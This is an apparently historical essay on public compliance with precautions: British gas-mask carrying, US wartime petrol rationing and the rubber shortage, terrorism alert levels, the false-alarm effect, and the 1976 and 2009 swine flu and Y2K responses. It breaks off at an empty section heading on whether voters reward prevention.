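In the 1930s, many people in Britain expected the next war to begin with bombers dropping poison gas on cities. The historian Mats Fridlund describes in *Keep Calm and Carry One* how the government handed out 35 million gas masks around the time of the Munich crisis in 1938, and eventually some 50 million. Each came in a cardboard box with a string to hang it from the shoulder, and an official booklet told people to carry it everywhere for as long as the war lasted. When war broke out in September 1939, by one estimate three in four Londoners carried theirs.

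Mass-Observation, a social research organisation that worked for the government, sent people into the streets to count gas-mask boxes. The Mass-Observation Archive's *Gas Masks 1939* lists counts from September 1939 to March 1943. The method was flawed because some boxes held sandwiches or make-up instead of a mask, and some people without a box had spare masks at home and at the office.

Within weeks, fewer people were carrying their gas masks. In early October 1939, a London park-keeper noticed that many shoppers had left their masks at home and thought the shoppers had "become bold again". Colleagues in a Glasgow office teased a young woman until she stopped taking her mask on errands. By the spring of 1940, so few people carried masks that Mass-Observation began reporting the number of people it saw with one instead of the percentage.

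The numbers rose again in April 1940, when Germany invaded Denmark and Norway; in May, when it invaded the Netherlands and Belgium; and in September, when the bombing of London began. None of these attacks on civilians involved gas. People seem to have responded to the general state of the war, which they could follow in the newspapers, rather than to new evidence about gas.

In August 1940, an MP asked the Home Secretary, Sir John Anderson, whether he would force people to carry gas masks. According to Hansard (1940), Anderson replied that he did not propose to make it a crime to go without one and preferred to rely on "the good sense of the public". He also said that he had made no estimate of how many people carried masks. A fine might have led more people to carry their mask boxes, but the police would have had to open the boxes to check that there were masks inside.

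The government tried persuasion instead. In the spring of 1941, a minister appealed to the public on the radio and officials produced a leaflet that about 60 percent of Londoners saw. This apparently led more people to carry their gas masks for a while, but the share carrying them fell to about 10 percent after Germany invaded the Soviet Union that June. A further campaign, with 400,000 posters, had little effect, though most people whom Mass-Observation asked about the posters approved of them. Many were bored of hearing about gas, some did not trust the masks, and others preferred not to think about the subject.

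Mass-Observation found that people who did not expect gas attacks carried their gas masks as often as those who did. Almost half the Londoners interviewed in March 1941 thought Germany would use gas, though the archive holds only about 50 replies. Mass-Observation concluded that carrying a mask was partly a response to anxiety, but P. E. Vernon, a psychologist at Glasgow University, thought it depended mainly on being a good citizen who did what the government said. *Curating the Good Citizen* (Grayzel, 2022) describes how the government encouraged that view.

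The gap between belief and behaviour is less strange given how small the risk could seem on any one day. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 50 percent chance of one gas attack on her city in the next year. The chance that it will come on a given day is then about 1 in 730, so she may expect gas and still leave her mask at home when she goes out for bread. An invasion across the Channel raises the chance of an attack that week, which would make her more careful for a time. This does not explain why people who expected no gas also carried masks, but habit or a sense of duty could.

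People brought their gas masks when they had a specific reason to. In June 1942, the London suburb of Richmond held a "Poison Gas Week", with notices warning of surprise attacks, and wardens released tear gas in the street. An observer saw people put their masks on promptly and masked shoppers queue for new potatoes. Because the notices had given people plenty of warning, the test is weak evidence of how they behaved on ordinary days.

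Two months later, the government announced that people in London and other danger areas no longer needed to carry masks, though they should keep them at hand at home. It said this would reduce wear and save rubber. After that, very few people carried their masks.

### Rationing petrol where there was plenty

Rubber was scarce because Japan had conquered most of the places that produced it. The United States lost 97 percent of its natural rubber supply, according to the economist Alexander Field's *The U.S. Rubber Famine during World War II* (2023). The country had used about 781,000 long tons in 1941, and its stockpile peaked in April 1942 at 634,000, less than ten months' supply at that rate. Most synthetic rubber factories were still being planned. About a million more tons were in the tyres of cars and trucks on the road.

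To save those tyres, the government had to get people to drive less, and the surest way was to limit their petrol. This was hard to explain because one part of the country also had a real petrol shortage. German submarines were sinking the tankers that supplied the East Coast, so the government had begun rationing petrol in 17 eastern states in May 1942. Elsewhere the storage tanks were full. A driver in Texas could see petrol at every filling station, which made rationing seem pointless.

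Government statements added to the confusion. In his *Broadcast to the Nation on Rubber* (1942), President Franklin Roosevelt told Americans that rubber was a problem everywhere but petrol only in certain regions. At a press conference that summer, according to a transcript from The American Presidency Project, he said that no two accounts of the rubber situation agreed. He called himself the country's greatest expert on scrap rubber and admitted that he didn't know how much there was. He proposed to find out by asking people to hand in what they had, but his admission, though honest, gave them little reason to make a sacrifice.

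*Shaking Public Morale*, a local newspaper editorial, complained that motorists were reading one contradictory official statement after another. Another press report, *U.S. Rubber Committee*, reprinted by Papers Past, said that petrol rationing would save tyres only if the public believed that rubber really would be scarce, and that the government's conflicting statements had not helped.

### Three investigators

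On 6 August 1942, Roosevelt vetoed a bill that would have set up a separate rubber agency. The same day, in his *Letter to Bernard M. Baruch Requesting a Survey of the Rubber Situation* (1942), he asked for a small committee of "distinguished and disinterested citizens" to investigate the rubber situation. Baruch was a financier who had directed American industrial mobilisation in the First World War. The other two members were James Conant, the president of Harvard, and Karl Compton, a physicist and president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The investigation took five weeks, with a technical staff of about 25.

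*Report of the Rubber Survey Committee* (Conant, Compton and Baruch, 1942) set out the rubber shortage as a sum that any reader could check. The United States had 578,000 tons of crude rubber on 1 July 1942 and could expect to import 53,000 more by January 1944, making 631,000. The armed forces, allies and other essential users would need 842,000 tons in that time, even if private cars got no new tyres. The deficit of 211,000 tons would have to come from factories that did not yet exist. Car tyres were also wearing out eight times as fast as people could replace them.

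The committee recommended nationwide petrol rationing to cut the average car's mileage from 6,700 to 5,000 a year, along with a speed limit of 35 miles an hour and compulsory tyre inspections. In return, people who needed to drive would get more new and repaired tyres than before. If the synthetic rubber arrived on schedule, the government might be able to loosen the limits by the end of 1943.

The committee saw a need for compulsion even though motorists had already cut their mileage from about 9,000 before the war. It thought they were driving less mainly because they feared running out of tyres, and would drive more as soon as the government promised replacements. It also wanted to assure those who were ready to save rubber that a less willing minority would not take advantage of them. This is close to what Levi later called contingent consent. For the same reason, the committee rejected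 any regional scheme as "unfair and futile".

Conant and colleagues told the public that the shortage, and the sacrifices it required, were the result of other people's mistakes. They criticised officials for indecision, quarrelling over authority and failing to take up a Soviet offer of technical help. Roosevelt had chosen the committee, and Baruch was an old confidant, so its independence was open to question. But its members had no obvious reason to embarrass the president, and their criticism may have made the warning easier to believe, much as Republican governors who contradicted Trump seem to have persuaded Democrats.

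Officials planned to begin rationing on 1 December, after the congressional elections, but opposition continued. TIME's *They Don't Understand* reported that 75 western congressmen demanded a further delay of 90 days. Roosevelt refused to wait. In a November *Letter to the Rubber Director and the Price Administrator* (1942), he blamed printing and transport problems for the delay since September and said the shortage had worsened in the meantime.

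In December, the Office of War Information's *Special Bulletin* (1942) gave volunteer speakers a list of ten objections they were likely to hear. These included claims that the country had enough rubber, that the speed limit alone would save enough, and that the plan's inventors all came from the East, though seven of the ten inventors were from the West. The bulletin blamed "selfish groups" for misleading the public, and oil interests did have money at stake. But people who were neither selfish nor misled could also wonder why Indiana should ration petrol that it could not send to New York.

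### Did the report change minds?

The Office of War Information's *U. S. Government Transportation Campaigns*, a plan for 1943 publicity, includes a national poll from December 1942, the month rationing began.

| Area | Thought national petrol rationing necessary | Believed there was a serious rubber shortage | Thought petrol rationing the best way to save rubber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already rationed before December | 79% | 74% | 84% |
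| Newly rationed | 67% | 67% | 82% |
| Some oil-producing areas | 40% | not given | not given |

These figures do not show that the committee changed anyone's mind. They date from three months after its report, and a fair test would need answers to the same questions from before September. Some people had probably believed in the shortage since the fall of Singapore, while others may have accepted rationing simply because it had started.

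In the newly rationed areas, 82 percent of people polled thought petrol rationing was the best way to save rubber, but only 67 percent thought it was necessary. At least 15 percent therefore accepted the method without accepting that the country needed it. They understood the link between petrol and tyres, which officials had worried was too complicated, but were not convinced there was an emergency.

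The low figure in the oil areas of Texas, Oklahoma and California fits the idea that visible plenty made people doubt the shortage. But many people there also earned their living from oil, and people can easily disbelieve a danger when the remedy would take away their jobs. British coal miners were in a similar position, since they worked close to the fuel and depended on it for their living. In May 1942, the Ministry of Information's *Fuel Rationing* (1942) reported that 53.5 percent of people approved of a proposal to ration fuel and 35.3 percent disapproved, but 60 percent of miners disapproved.

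By March 1943, the Office of War Information had concluded that it had "shouted" about the rubber shortage for so long that repeating the message no longer worked. Mass-Observation had found roughly the same thing about poison gas. The Office advised publicists to appeal to self-interest, because it thought drivers would slow down more readily to keep their own cars running than to win a war they already expected to win.

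The committee had a clearer effect on the president. *Sorry No Gas*, a 1979 American Heritage history, describes Roosevelt as convinced well before September that the country needed petrol rationing, but afraid of how car owners would vote. The committee's backing made it easier for him to act.

The doubters were wrong about the rubber. The stock of natural rubber kept falling until the end of 1944, when it stood at 93,650 tons, according to Field. That was below the 100,000 tons the committee had called a vital minimum to carry into 1944. Manufacturers still needed natural rubber to mix with the synthetic kind, and Field thinks the country would have run out had the war continued into 1946.

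### Did Americans drive less?

American Heritage calls the results of rationing "startlingly effective". The average distance driven per car fell 34 percent, from 9,663 miles in 1941 to 6,366 in 1943, the first full year of national rationing.

However, a good part of that reduction came before national rationing. The committee estimated that average mileage had already fallen by 26 percent, from 9,000 to 6,700. The two sets of estimates start from different pre-war figures, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that national rationing itself reduced mileage by much less than 34 percent. Mileage also remained well above the target of 5,000. Rationing may still have done what the committee wanted if it kept people from going back to their old habits once they could get tyres again.

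As with the lockdowns of 2020, many people changed their behaviour before the law required it, for a mixture of reasons. Between September 1941 and September 1942, petrol sales fell by 43 percent in the rationed East and by 18 percent in the rest of the country, according to the Office of War Information. Rationing accounts for only part of the 25-point difference, because eastern filling stations often had nothing to sell. Outside the East, people had a reason besides public spirit to drive less, because the government had stopped the sale of new tyres to ordinary motorists four days after Pearl Harbor.

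### Points, stickers and neighbours

Governments on both sides of the Atlantic rationed many foods by giving everyone the same entitlement. Each person could buy a fixed amount of a few staples, such as sugar. For goods that varied more, such as tinned food, people received a number of points, and each item required a certain number of points as well as money. A family could choose between a lot of a plentiful food and a little of a scarce one, but a rich family had no more points than a poor one of the same size.

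The American government rationed petrol by need. Every car owner got a basic A ration, at first four gallons a week, enough for about 60 miles. People with a longer journey to work could apply for a B ration. Those whose driving mattered to the war effort or public welfare, such as doctors and workers in war factories, could apply for a C ration. About half of all owners got a B or C ration. The driver wrote the car's number on each coupon, and the filling station had to pass the coupons on to its wholesaler to get its next delivery.

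Whether this was fair depended on who judged need. The Office of Price Administration (OPA), which ran the system, left most decisions to some 5,600 local boards, staffed largely by unpaid volunteers and usually drawn from both parties. Board members often knew whether an applicant really drove 20 miles to work, which made them harder to cheat but also made favouritism easier. One woman in Dunkirk, New York, wrote to ask her board to refuse her husband extra petrol because he wanted it to see other women.

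Each car also displayed its ration letter on the windscreen. A neighbour who saw a car with a C sticker outside a beach hotel could suspect the driver of misusing the ration, so the stickers added social pressure to the legal penalties.

### How large was the black market?

American Heritage estimates that, at its worst in the winter of 1943–44, the black market took about 5 percent of the petrol set aside for civilians, or 2.5 million gallons a day. This is the best single figure for its size, but illegal trade leaves few reliable records, and other estimates from the time are hard to reconcile with it. Newsweek quoted Chester Bowles, then the head of the OPA, as saying that trade in illegal coupons came to a billion dollars a month. If both figures were right, buyers would have paid about $13 in coupons for each gallon. Filling stations were buying illegal coupons for 8 to 15 cents each,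 so the billion dollars must be far too high or must cover much more than petrol.

Criminals got coupons by stealing or forging them. In the first 18 months, thieves robbed local boards 650 times and took coupons for 300 million gallons, only about six days' supply for the whole country.

Dealers broke the rules much more widely than the 5 percent might suggest. Marshall Clinard, a sociologist who studied the black market as white-collar crime, concluded that between one in five and one in two filling-station operators had taken part at some time. The range is wide, and "at some time" may mean selling a single tankful to a regular customer. Both figures can be true, since many dealers could cheat a little while most petrol still went where the government meant it to go.

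Neither figure includes people who used a friend's spare coupons. Attendants generally ignored this practice, which did not increase the country's total petrol allotment but probably wore out more tyres.

The black market also made it harder to believe in the shortage. Drivers reasoned that if a man at the bar could always supply coupons, there was probably enough petrol for everybody. People are particularly likely to suspect this when they cannot see the shortage, because they have little else to judge it by. A small amount of cheating can then weaken belief in the shortage and so encourage more cheating.

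### Fair shares, or something else?

People who look back on rationing often say the public accepted it because everyone shared the burden. Modern experiments have tested whether fairness increases support for a policy, but in wartime fairness coincided with police, full employment and a common enemy, so it is difficult to tell which of these led people to accept rationing.

In the first weeks of petrol rationing in the eastern United States, some drivers obtained X cards, which allowed unlimited petrol for essential use. Newspapers jeered when it emerged that 200 members of Congress had them. In Nassau County, New York, citizens "who thought it over" handed back 500 X cards, according to TIME's *First Blow*. They may have been ashamed of taking more than their share, but motorcycle police were also stopping drivers and asking anyone with an X card to explain the journey, so it is hard to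 tell why the cards were returned.

Enforcement mattered. Nobody faced a penalty for leaving a gas mask at home, and by mid-1941 about nine in ten people did. But a driver without a coupon had to find a dishonest dealer to buy gasoline. The Office of Price Administration (OPA) could also cut off dealers' supplies, as it did to 64 filling stations and garages around New York, Newark and Philadelphia in the summer of 1942, according to the Office for Emergency Management's *Victory*. The black market began to shrink in the winter of 1944–45, after the OPA learned to trace false coupons to the stations that used them. Still, there were 225,000 filling stations, and inspectors could not have controlled them all if most dealers and drivers had refused to cooperate.

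Full employment and plenty of overtime left many families better off than they had been in the 1930s, which made limits on driving easier to bear. High wages also gave people the money to buy petrol illegally, and there was little else to spend it on.

Patriotism is the most popular explanation for wartime compliance, and the summer of 1941 offers a rough comparison. The United States was still at peace, but it had lent tankers to Britain and the East Coast was running short of petrol. Harold Ickes, the official in charge of petroleum, asked motorists to cut unnecessary driving. Most ignored him, and American cars burned over 10 percent more fuel that year than in 1940. A year later, with the country at war, drivers in areas with no rationing had cut their purchases by 18 percent. Patriotism may account for some of that drop, but drivers also had reason to drive less because they could no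 longer get new tyres.

The most useful comparison is between gasoline rationing and the ban on pleasure driving, both of which the OPA imposed on the same drivers during the war. The ban began in the East in January 1943 and applied even to motorists using their own lawful ration. Inspectors questioned people on their way to concerts and wedding receptions. Owners could make one trip to close up a summer house but could not stay there for pleasure. Drivers who had put up with coupons were indignant, and the New York Automobile Club accused the inspectors of "Gestapo methods". Bowles, who was then running rationing in Connecticut, later called the ban a "fiasco" that nobody could enforce. The OPA withdrew it in September.

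The war, wages and patriotism were the same under both rules, so they cannot explain why the ban went so much worse. People seem to have objected to it because it was petty and punished those who had kept within their ration. However, the ban was also much harder to enforce, since an inspector can count coupons but has to guess why somebody is driving. American Heritage links the black market to rules of this kind, but the black market peaked some months after the ban ended, so resentment of the ban cannot have been its main cause.

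Bowles, who had run the largest rationing system in American history, came to believe that between 2 and 5 percent of people were dishonest by nature, 20 percent would obey any rule, and the other 75 percent wanted to be honest but did not want to be suckers. This was his impression, not a survey result, but Levi would later use the same word, "suckers." If Bowles was roughly right, fairness and enforcement are not really rival explanations, because punishing cheats helps reassure everyone else that the burden is shared.

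### After the war

The American government ended petrol rationing on the evening of 15 August 1945, within hours of the celebrations of victory over Japan. Other controls lasted longer and met more resistance. Price controls lapsed in the summer of 1946. When the government restored them on meat, farmers held back their cattle and butchers ran out of meat. President Truman lifted the controls on meat that October, three weeks before his party lost both houses of Congress.

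Britain kept food rationing until 1954, nine years after the war. From 1946 to 1948 it rationed bread, which it had not done while German submarines were attacking its supply ships. The Conservatives campaigned against controls and returned to power in 1951, although Labour, which had kept rationing in place, won slightly more votes.

Support for rationing in Britain weakened after the war ended in 1945, even though rationing still gave equal shares, the penalties remained and there was still full employment. This suggests that those conditions were not enough to sustain consent. The war had been the reason for rationing that people found easiest to accept. The later shortages came from debt, bad harvests and the needs of other countries, which were harder to explain than submarine attacks. But people had also lived with rationing for years by then, and many other issues affected the election,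 so the British case does not show whether support weakened because the war had ended or because people were tired of rationing.

### Oil shortages in peacetime

In 1973, Arab oil producers stopped selling to the United States because it had supported Israel in that year's war. The National WWII Museum's *Should We Continue Rationing Gasoline After the War?* describes long queues at filling stations and drivers who bought locks for their petrol tanks. The queues returned in 1979, after the revolution in Iran, and some states let drivers buy petrol only on odd or even dates, depending on their number plates.

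The fuel shortage of the 1970s was easier to see than the shortage of 1942, yet many Americans suspected that the oil companies had invented or exaggerated it to raise prices. Motorists could see the queues at filling stations, but not what caused them. Because the country still produced much of its own oil, they could accept that there was an embargo and still doubt that it explained an empty pump in Ohio. They had to take the government's word about the cause, just as people in 1942 had to take its word that a shortage existed, and the Watergate scandal had given them reason to distrust the government.

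Even so, they had not turned against rationing as a method. In a federal telephone survey from the mid-1970s, the National Energy Information Center's *Public's use of automobiles and attitudes toward three gasoline allocation options*, interviewers asked people to judge three ways of restricting petrol: a large price rise, ration coupons, or a ban on using one's car for two or three days a week. Coupons were clearly the most popular and met the least opposition. Because no war encouraged this preference, it is better evidence for the appeal of fair shares than anything from the 1940s. But the interviewers did not ask whether petrol should be restricted at all, so a person who thought the crisis was a fraud could still have picked coupons as the least bad option.

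## What do false alarms and disasters that never come do to belief?

American drivers in the 1970s could see the queues at filling stations, even if they doubted the official explanation for them. But when the United States introduced colour-coded terrorism alerts in March 2002, six months after the September 11 attacks, nobody outside the government could see the evidence behind them. If no attack followed, the alert might have scared the attackers off, or there might never have been any.

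### Five colours

The Homeland Security Advisory System ran from green (low risk) through blue, yellow and orange to red (severe). A council that included the president, the vice president and the heads of the security agencies chose the level. Shapiro and Cohen (2007) point out in *Color Bind* that the directive creating the system never explained what evidence each colour required, although a government counterterrorism plan from January 2001 had done so for its own alert levels. The directive also combined the likelihood of an attack with its severity, so orange could mean a probable small bombing or an improbable catastrophe.

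Between 2002 and mid-2007, the US terrorism threat level never fell below yellow, and it rose to orange eight times. The first five of these alerts covered the whole country, and the later ones covered only particular industries. The government used red once, for three days in August 2006, for flights from Britain. It put the rest of aviation on orange at the same time, and the airlines were still on orange in November 2010, according to the Department of Homeland Security's web page *Homeland Security Advisory System* (2010).

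Officials told the public little, partly to protect their sources and partly because the colour-coded alert system was unfinished. Its designers expected federal agencies and local officials to spend a year planning what to do at each level, and then to follow those plans when the colour changed, but most never wrote them. An advisory issued with the orange alert of May 2003 listed nuclear power plants, dams, petrol stations, bridges, tunnels and banks among the possible targets, and suggested that businesses consider installing caller ID. That Christmas the government raised the level again and told people to carry on with their holiday trips.

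In a March 2003 poll, 73 percent of Americans could name the current alert level. Other polls from the period found that 57 percent thought the system gave useful information, but only 9 percent had changed their daily routine because of an alert, though it is hard to say what people should have done in response.

People also began to suspect the government's motives. In February 2003 officials lowered the terror alert level from orange to yellow, citing among other things the end of the Muslim pilgrimage season. An anonymous official told reporters that the administration wanted to be able to raise the level when the war with Iraq began without going to red. The administration raised it back to orange 18 days later. By August 2004, 40 percent of Americans thought increases in the level were at least partly political.

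A task force that reviewed the system in 2009 found indifference at best and "a disturbing lack of public confidence" at worst, according to Government Executive's *Task force proposes new three-level alert system* (2009). In 2011 the department replaced the colours with the National Terrorism Advisory System. Its alerts describe a particular threat and expire on a set date unless the secretary of homeland security extends them, as Sacramento County's *The National Terrorism Advisory System (NTAS)* explains. The new system avoided false alarms by issuing no alerts for years, and *The Problem of Warning* (Grossman, 2015) describes it as silent since its inception.

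### Did alerts make the president more popular?

Robb Willer, then a graduate student in sociology at Cornell University, tested whether terrorism warnings raised the president's approval ratings. He compared 26 occasions between February 2001 and May 2004 when a federal agency reported a greater threat of terrorism with 131 Gallup polls, according to an Associated Press report in The New York Sun's *Election Desk*. In the week after a warning, George W. Bush's approval was 2.75 points higher on average. Approval of his handling of the economy also rose. The Cornell Daily Sun's *Grad Finds Correlation Between Warnings, Approval* (2004) reports that Willer included the question about the economy to look for a halo effect, in which a good opinion of one quality spreads to others.

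A rise of 2.75 points is within the margin of error of a single poll, but chance errors mostly cancel out over 26 warnings. The timing of the warnings is a bigger problem. The government issued the orange alert of 17 March 2003 just before it invaded Iraq, and Bush's approval then jumped by about 13 points. That jump alone would add half a point to the average over 26 warnings. Willer controlled for the economy and other major events, but with so few warnings the result depends heavily on how well those controls worked. He also could not measure how long the rise lasted.

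Warnings may also have followed changes in approval. Whitaker, in *Terrorism warnings as strategic appeals*, found that warnings coincided with lower approval, and took this as a sign that officials timed them to help the president. If they did, some of the later rise would have happened anyway, because an unusually bad week in the polls tends to be followed by a more normal one. But Bush's approval declined gradually for most of this period, so warnings could have coincided with low ratings without anyone planning it.

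Other researchers did not find the effect. Davis and Silver (2004), in *The Threat of Terrorism, Presidential Approval, and the 2004 Election*, used national surveys and a series of surveys in Michigan, and found that orange alerts made people more worried about another attack but did not raise approval of President Bush. Soon after September 11, the people most worried about terrorism were more likely than others to approve of Bush, but by the spring of 2004 they were less likely to do so.

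In a later experiment, Willer and Adams (2008), in *The Threat of Terrorism and Support for the 2008 Presidential Candidates*, showed about half of 1,282 Americans a news story about an imminent al-Qaeda attack. Readers became more concerned about security, but their choice between Barack Obama and John McCain did not change overall. Political moderates became less favourable to McCain, whose policies resembled Bush's. McCain was not president, so this does not refute the earlier study, but it suggests that a reminder of danger helps a leader only while people think the leader is handling the danger well.

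If the alerts raised approval at all, the gain was small and brief, and it seems not to have been worth the suspicion they created. In 2004 the presidential candidate Howard Dean said on television that it was impossible to know how much of the latest alert was real and how much was politics. That alert was one of the more specific ones, concerning particular financial buildings.

### How an alert loses its force

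Shapiro and Cohen argue that the system wasted trust because it spent it on every alert and had no way of earning any back. They use Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of new evidence:

*P(attack given alert) = P(attack) × P(alert given attack) ÷ P(alert)*

The last term counts true and false alerts together. Suppose people think there is a 1 percent chance of an attack in any month, and that the government issues an alert before 80 percent of attacks and in 8 percent of the months without an attack. An alert then raises the believed chance of an attack to about 9 percent. After a few alerts with no attack, people revise their 8 percent estimate to 30 percent, and the next alert raises the believed chance of an attack to only 2.6 percent.

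A shop owner also wants to know the risk to one particular shop. If the alert covers 10,000 possible targets, a 9 percent chance of an attack somewhere means about a 1 in 110,000 chance for each. If it covers 100 buildings, the chance is about 1 in 1,100. Officials can therefore make an alert more persuasive by earning trust or by being specific. Shapiro and Cohen prefer trust, because specific warnings can expose sources and lead everyone not on the list to relax, which may send the attackers to those targets instead.

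An alert that works does not strengthen public belief, because the result is a month with no attack, which looks the same to the public as a false alarm. None of the eight alerts ended because the police had broken up a plot. Only the August 2004 alert was publicly linked to later arrests, which were in London, and there is no evidence that the alert led to them.

The behaviour of local officials fits the argument. Police in Phoenix worked 12-hour shifts during the first orange alert, in September 2002, but not during later ones. But overtime is expensive, and the federal government repaid only part of the cost, and only to some places, so a police chief could have believed the later alerts just as much and lacked the money to respond the same way.

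### Breznitz's cancelled shocks

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied this loss of credibility in the laboratory. In the experiments behind *Cry Wolf* (1984), he told participants they would receive an electric shock and recorded physical signs of fear while they waited. He then cancelled the shock and later threatened them with another. They were less frightened the second time, which he called the false-alarm effect.

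In some versions, participants could protect themselves. They had three minutes, divided among three successive warnings, and most of those who acted did so as soon as the first warning began. Breznitz then used his instructions to vary how long people had to decide, hoping to separate the effect of false alarms on fear from their effect on behaviour. The difference matters to governments because they need people to take shelter, whether or not they feel afraid.

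A cancelled shock in a laboratory is an unusually clear false alarm. The warning comes from one source, volunteers have no other way to judge the threat, and everyone in the room knows that the shock did not happen. Outside the laboratory, a storm that misses one town may hit the next, and people disagree about whether the warning was a false alarm.

### Tornado warnings

American tornado warnings are a better test, because the weather service issues thousands of them and roughly three in four are false alarms. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornado deaths and injuries in places with different records of false alarms. Where the false-alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher (a fairly typical difference between places), tornadoes killed 12 to 29 percent more people than they otherwise would have.

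A survey by Trainor and colleagues found that people took less protective action in counties with more false alarms. In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) later surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States and found that a county's false-alarm ratio did not predict whether people took shelter. People who thought false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to take shelter. In both studies, people's estimates of the false-alarm ratio were unrelated to the actual ratio. Since few people seem to keep track of false alarms, any effect on behaviour probably comes through habit or the example of neighbours.

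Death records and surveys can also give different results without either being wrong. Suppose 80 of every 100 people in a tornado's path take shelter, and those who don't are ten times as likely to die. If false alarms reduce the number who shelter to 75, deaths rise by 16 percent, which is within Simmons and Sutter's range. A survey could easily miss a change of five people in a hundred, particularly as it relies on people's accounts of what they did and excludes those who died. False alarms may well have only a small effect on behaviour and still increase deaths.

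It also seems possible to limit the damage. *False Alarms and Near Misses* (Mackie, 2023), a briefing note for University College London's Warning Research Centre, advises that people usually respond as well as before if they understand why a warning was wrong, and that repeated false alarms differ from a single one. Mackie's doctoral research on Australian bushfires found that tiredness with warnings made people pay less attention to them. However, according to Bushfire CRC's *Psychological preparedness for bushfires*, this tiredness was highest at the start of the fire season and then declined, which is the opposite of what one would expect if each warning made people more tired of them.

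Officials may overestimate the effect for this reason. The conference paper *'Deaf Ears'* describes emergency managers who are tempted to delay a warning or play down a danger because they worry people will tire of the message. British officials had a similar worry about fatigue in March 2020.

### Sirens in the summer of 1940

Air-raid sirens in Britain gave constant false alarms about a real danger. A siren covered a whole district, so most people who heard it on a given night would not have had a bomb fall near them. The Ministry of Information's *Daily Report on Morale* for 29 August 1940, a secret summary of public opinion, records "widespread and adverse criticism" of how the authorities used the sirens.

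People complained about missed raids as much as about unnecessary warnings. In Manchester the all-clear sounded long before the bombing stopped, and on the previous night the bombs started falling only after the all-clear. Norwich spent long periods under warning with brief breaks, while bombs fell on Cambridge without a siren. In the north-west, people were setting up their own lookouts and asking for more local warnings. Many people in Wales were confident they could tell a German engine from a British one by ear.

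Yet slightly more people were going to shelters, and many had stayed there throughout the previous night's warning. They had lost confidence in the siren but still believed in the threat from bombers, because bombs kept falling. The private lookouts were a sensible way to get a more precise warning, and the government soon encouraged factories to post spotters on their roofs so that work could continue until planes were close.

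By late September, after weeks of heavy bombing, 71 percent of Londoners were sleeping in their own homes, 25 percent in their own shelters and 4 percent in public ones, according to the Ministry of Information's *Weekly Report by Home Intelligence* (1940). The most common reason people gave for staying at home was that nowhere was safe, and most of them slept on the ground floor or in the basement. In terms of the decision rule, they believed the risk was as high as ever but expected a shelter to prevent little of the harm, so the false-alarm effect does not explain their choice.

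The reports summarize the impressions of officials and observers around the country, and only some of their figures come from proper surveys. Still, they suggest that frequent false alarms do the most damage when the alarm is people's only evidence that the danger exists, as it was for Americans under an orange alert.

### When nothing happens

A measure that prevents a disaster removes the visible evidence that it was needed. People often call this the prevention paradox, although epidemiologists use that name for a measure that helps a population a great deal but offers little to each person who takes part.

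The absence of a disaster is weak evidence about whether the danger was real, and the more effective the precaution, the weaker the evidence. Suppose somebody thinks a danger is equally likely to be real or imaginary, and that the measure against it had a 90 percent chance of preventing disaster if it was real. When no disaster comes, their belief that the danger was real should fall only from 50 to 47 percent. If the measure had just a 50 percent chance of working, the belief should fall to 33 percent. A person who takes the absence of a disaster as proof of fraud is therefore mistaken, as is an official who takes it as proof of success.

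### Swine flu, 1976

In early 1976 a new influenza virus infected soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and one recruit died. The virus seemed to be related to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed tens of millions of people. Experts could not say how likely another pandemic was, but in March President Gerald Ford followed their advice and announced a plan to vaccinate every American.

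Vaccination began in October and reached more than 40 million people in about ten weeks. By then the virus had shown no sign of spreading outside the base. In December the government suspended the programme because some recipients had developed Guillain–Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. The vaccine caused roughly one extra case for every 100,000 people vaccinated, a risk that was hard to defend without a pandemic.

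This was a false alarm. The vaccine cannot have prevented a pandemic, because the virus had disappeared months before anyone received a dose. That does not prove the government overreacted, since even a small chance of another pandemic like that of 1918 justified a good deal of expense in March. In *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), their review for the health secretary, Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg criticised officials for deciding everything at once. Officials could have made the vaccine in the spring and given it only if the virus spread, as some scientists proposed at the time. Instead they announced no conditions for stopping the programme, so they could not stop it without embarrassment.

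### Swine flu, 2009

A new flu virus appeared in Mexico and the United States in April 2009, and the World Health Organization (WHO) declared a pandemic in June. In July, British planners published a worst case of 65,000 deaths in the United Kingdom. The final official count was 457. France ordered 94 million doses of vaccine but vaccinated fewer than one in ten of its people.

Laboratories confirmed about 18,500 deaths worldwide from the 2009 H1N1 flu, fewer than an ordinary flu season is thought to cause, and a committee of the Council of Europe accused the WHO of exaggerating the danger. But most people who die of flu never have a laboratory test. In 2012 Fatimah Dawood and colleagues estimated in The Lancet Infectious Diseases that the virus had killed about 284,500 people in its first year, about 15 times the confirmed number. Around four in five of those who died were under 65, whereas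 seasonal flu mostly kills older people.

The danger was real, but much smaller in rich countries than their governments had prepared for. Vaccination explains only a little of that difference. In the United States, the autumn wave peaked in October, before most people could get the vaccine, and Republicans and Democrats differed in how willing they were to take it. "Neither success nor overreaction" is probably the fairest description of the response, because governments had to order vaccine before they knew how severe the virus was. But governments made it easy for people to accuse them of crying wolf, because readers take a worst case meant for planning as a forecast once a newspaper prints it.

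The reaction may have affected governments more than the public. France had about a billion surgical masks in its state reserve after 2009 and only 117 million when COVID-19 arrived. Budget cuts and a decision to leave stockpiling to employers were major causes of the decline, but ministers also remembered that the health minister had been mocked for buying so much in 2009.

### The year 2000

Many older computer programs stored years as two digits, so they would read 2000 as 1900. People feared that banks, power stations and air traffic control would fail at midnight on 31 December 1999. The Commerce Department estimated that American businesses and governments spent about $100 billion finding and correcting the fault. Almost nothing happened, and many people decided that the scare had been a hoax or a way for consultants to make money.

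This danger differed from both flu scares because engineers could inspect it. They could set a test system's clock forward, watch the program fail, correct it and run the test again. Some of the faults they missed caused harm. A hospital computer in Sheffield, in northern England, miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them received wrong results for their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. The United States temporarily lost data from some of its spy satellites.

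The best evidence for overreaction to the Y2K bug is that countries such as Italy and Russia started late, spent far less and had few serious problems. But they depended less on old computer systems, and they could use corrected software that companies elsewhere had already paid for. Many small firms also did nothing beforehand and repaired what broke in January. This suggests that the work on large, interconnected systems such as banking succeeded and that a good part of the money spent on checking minor equipment was wasted, so engineers and sceptics could each find a true example to support their view.

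### Do voters reward prevention?

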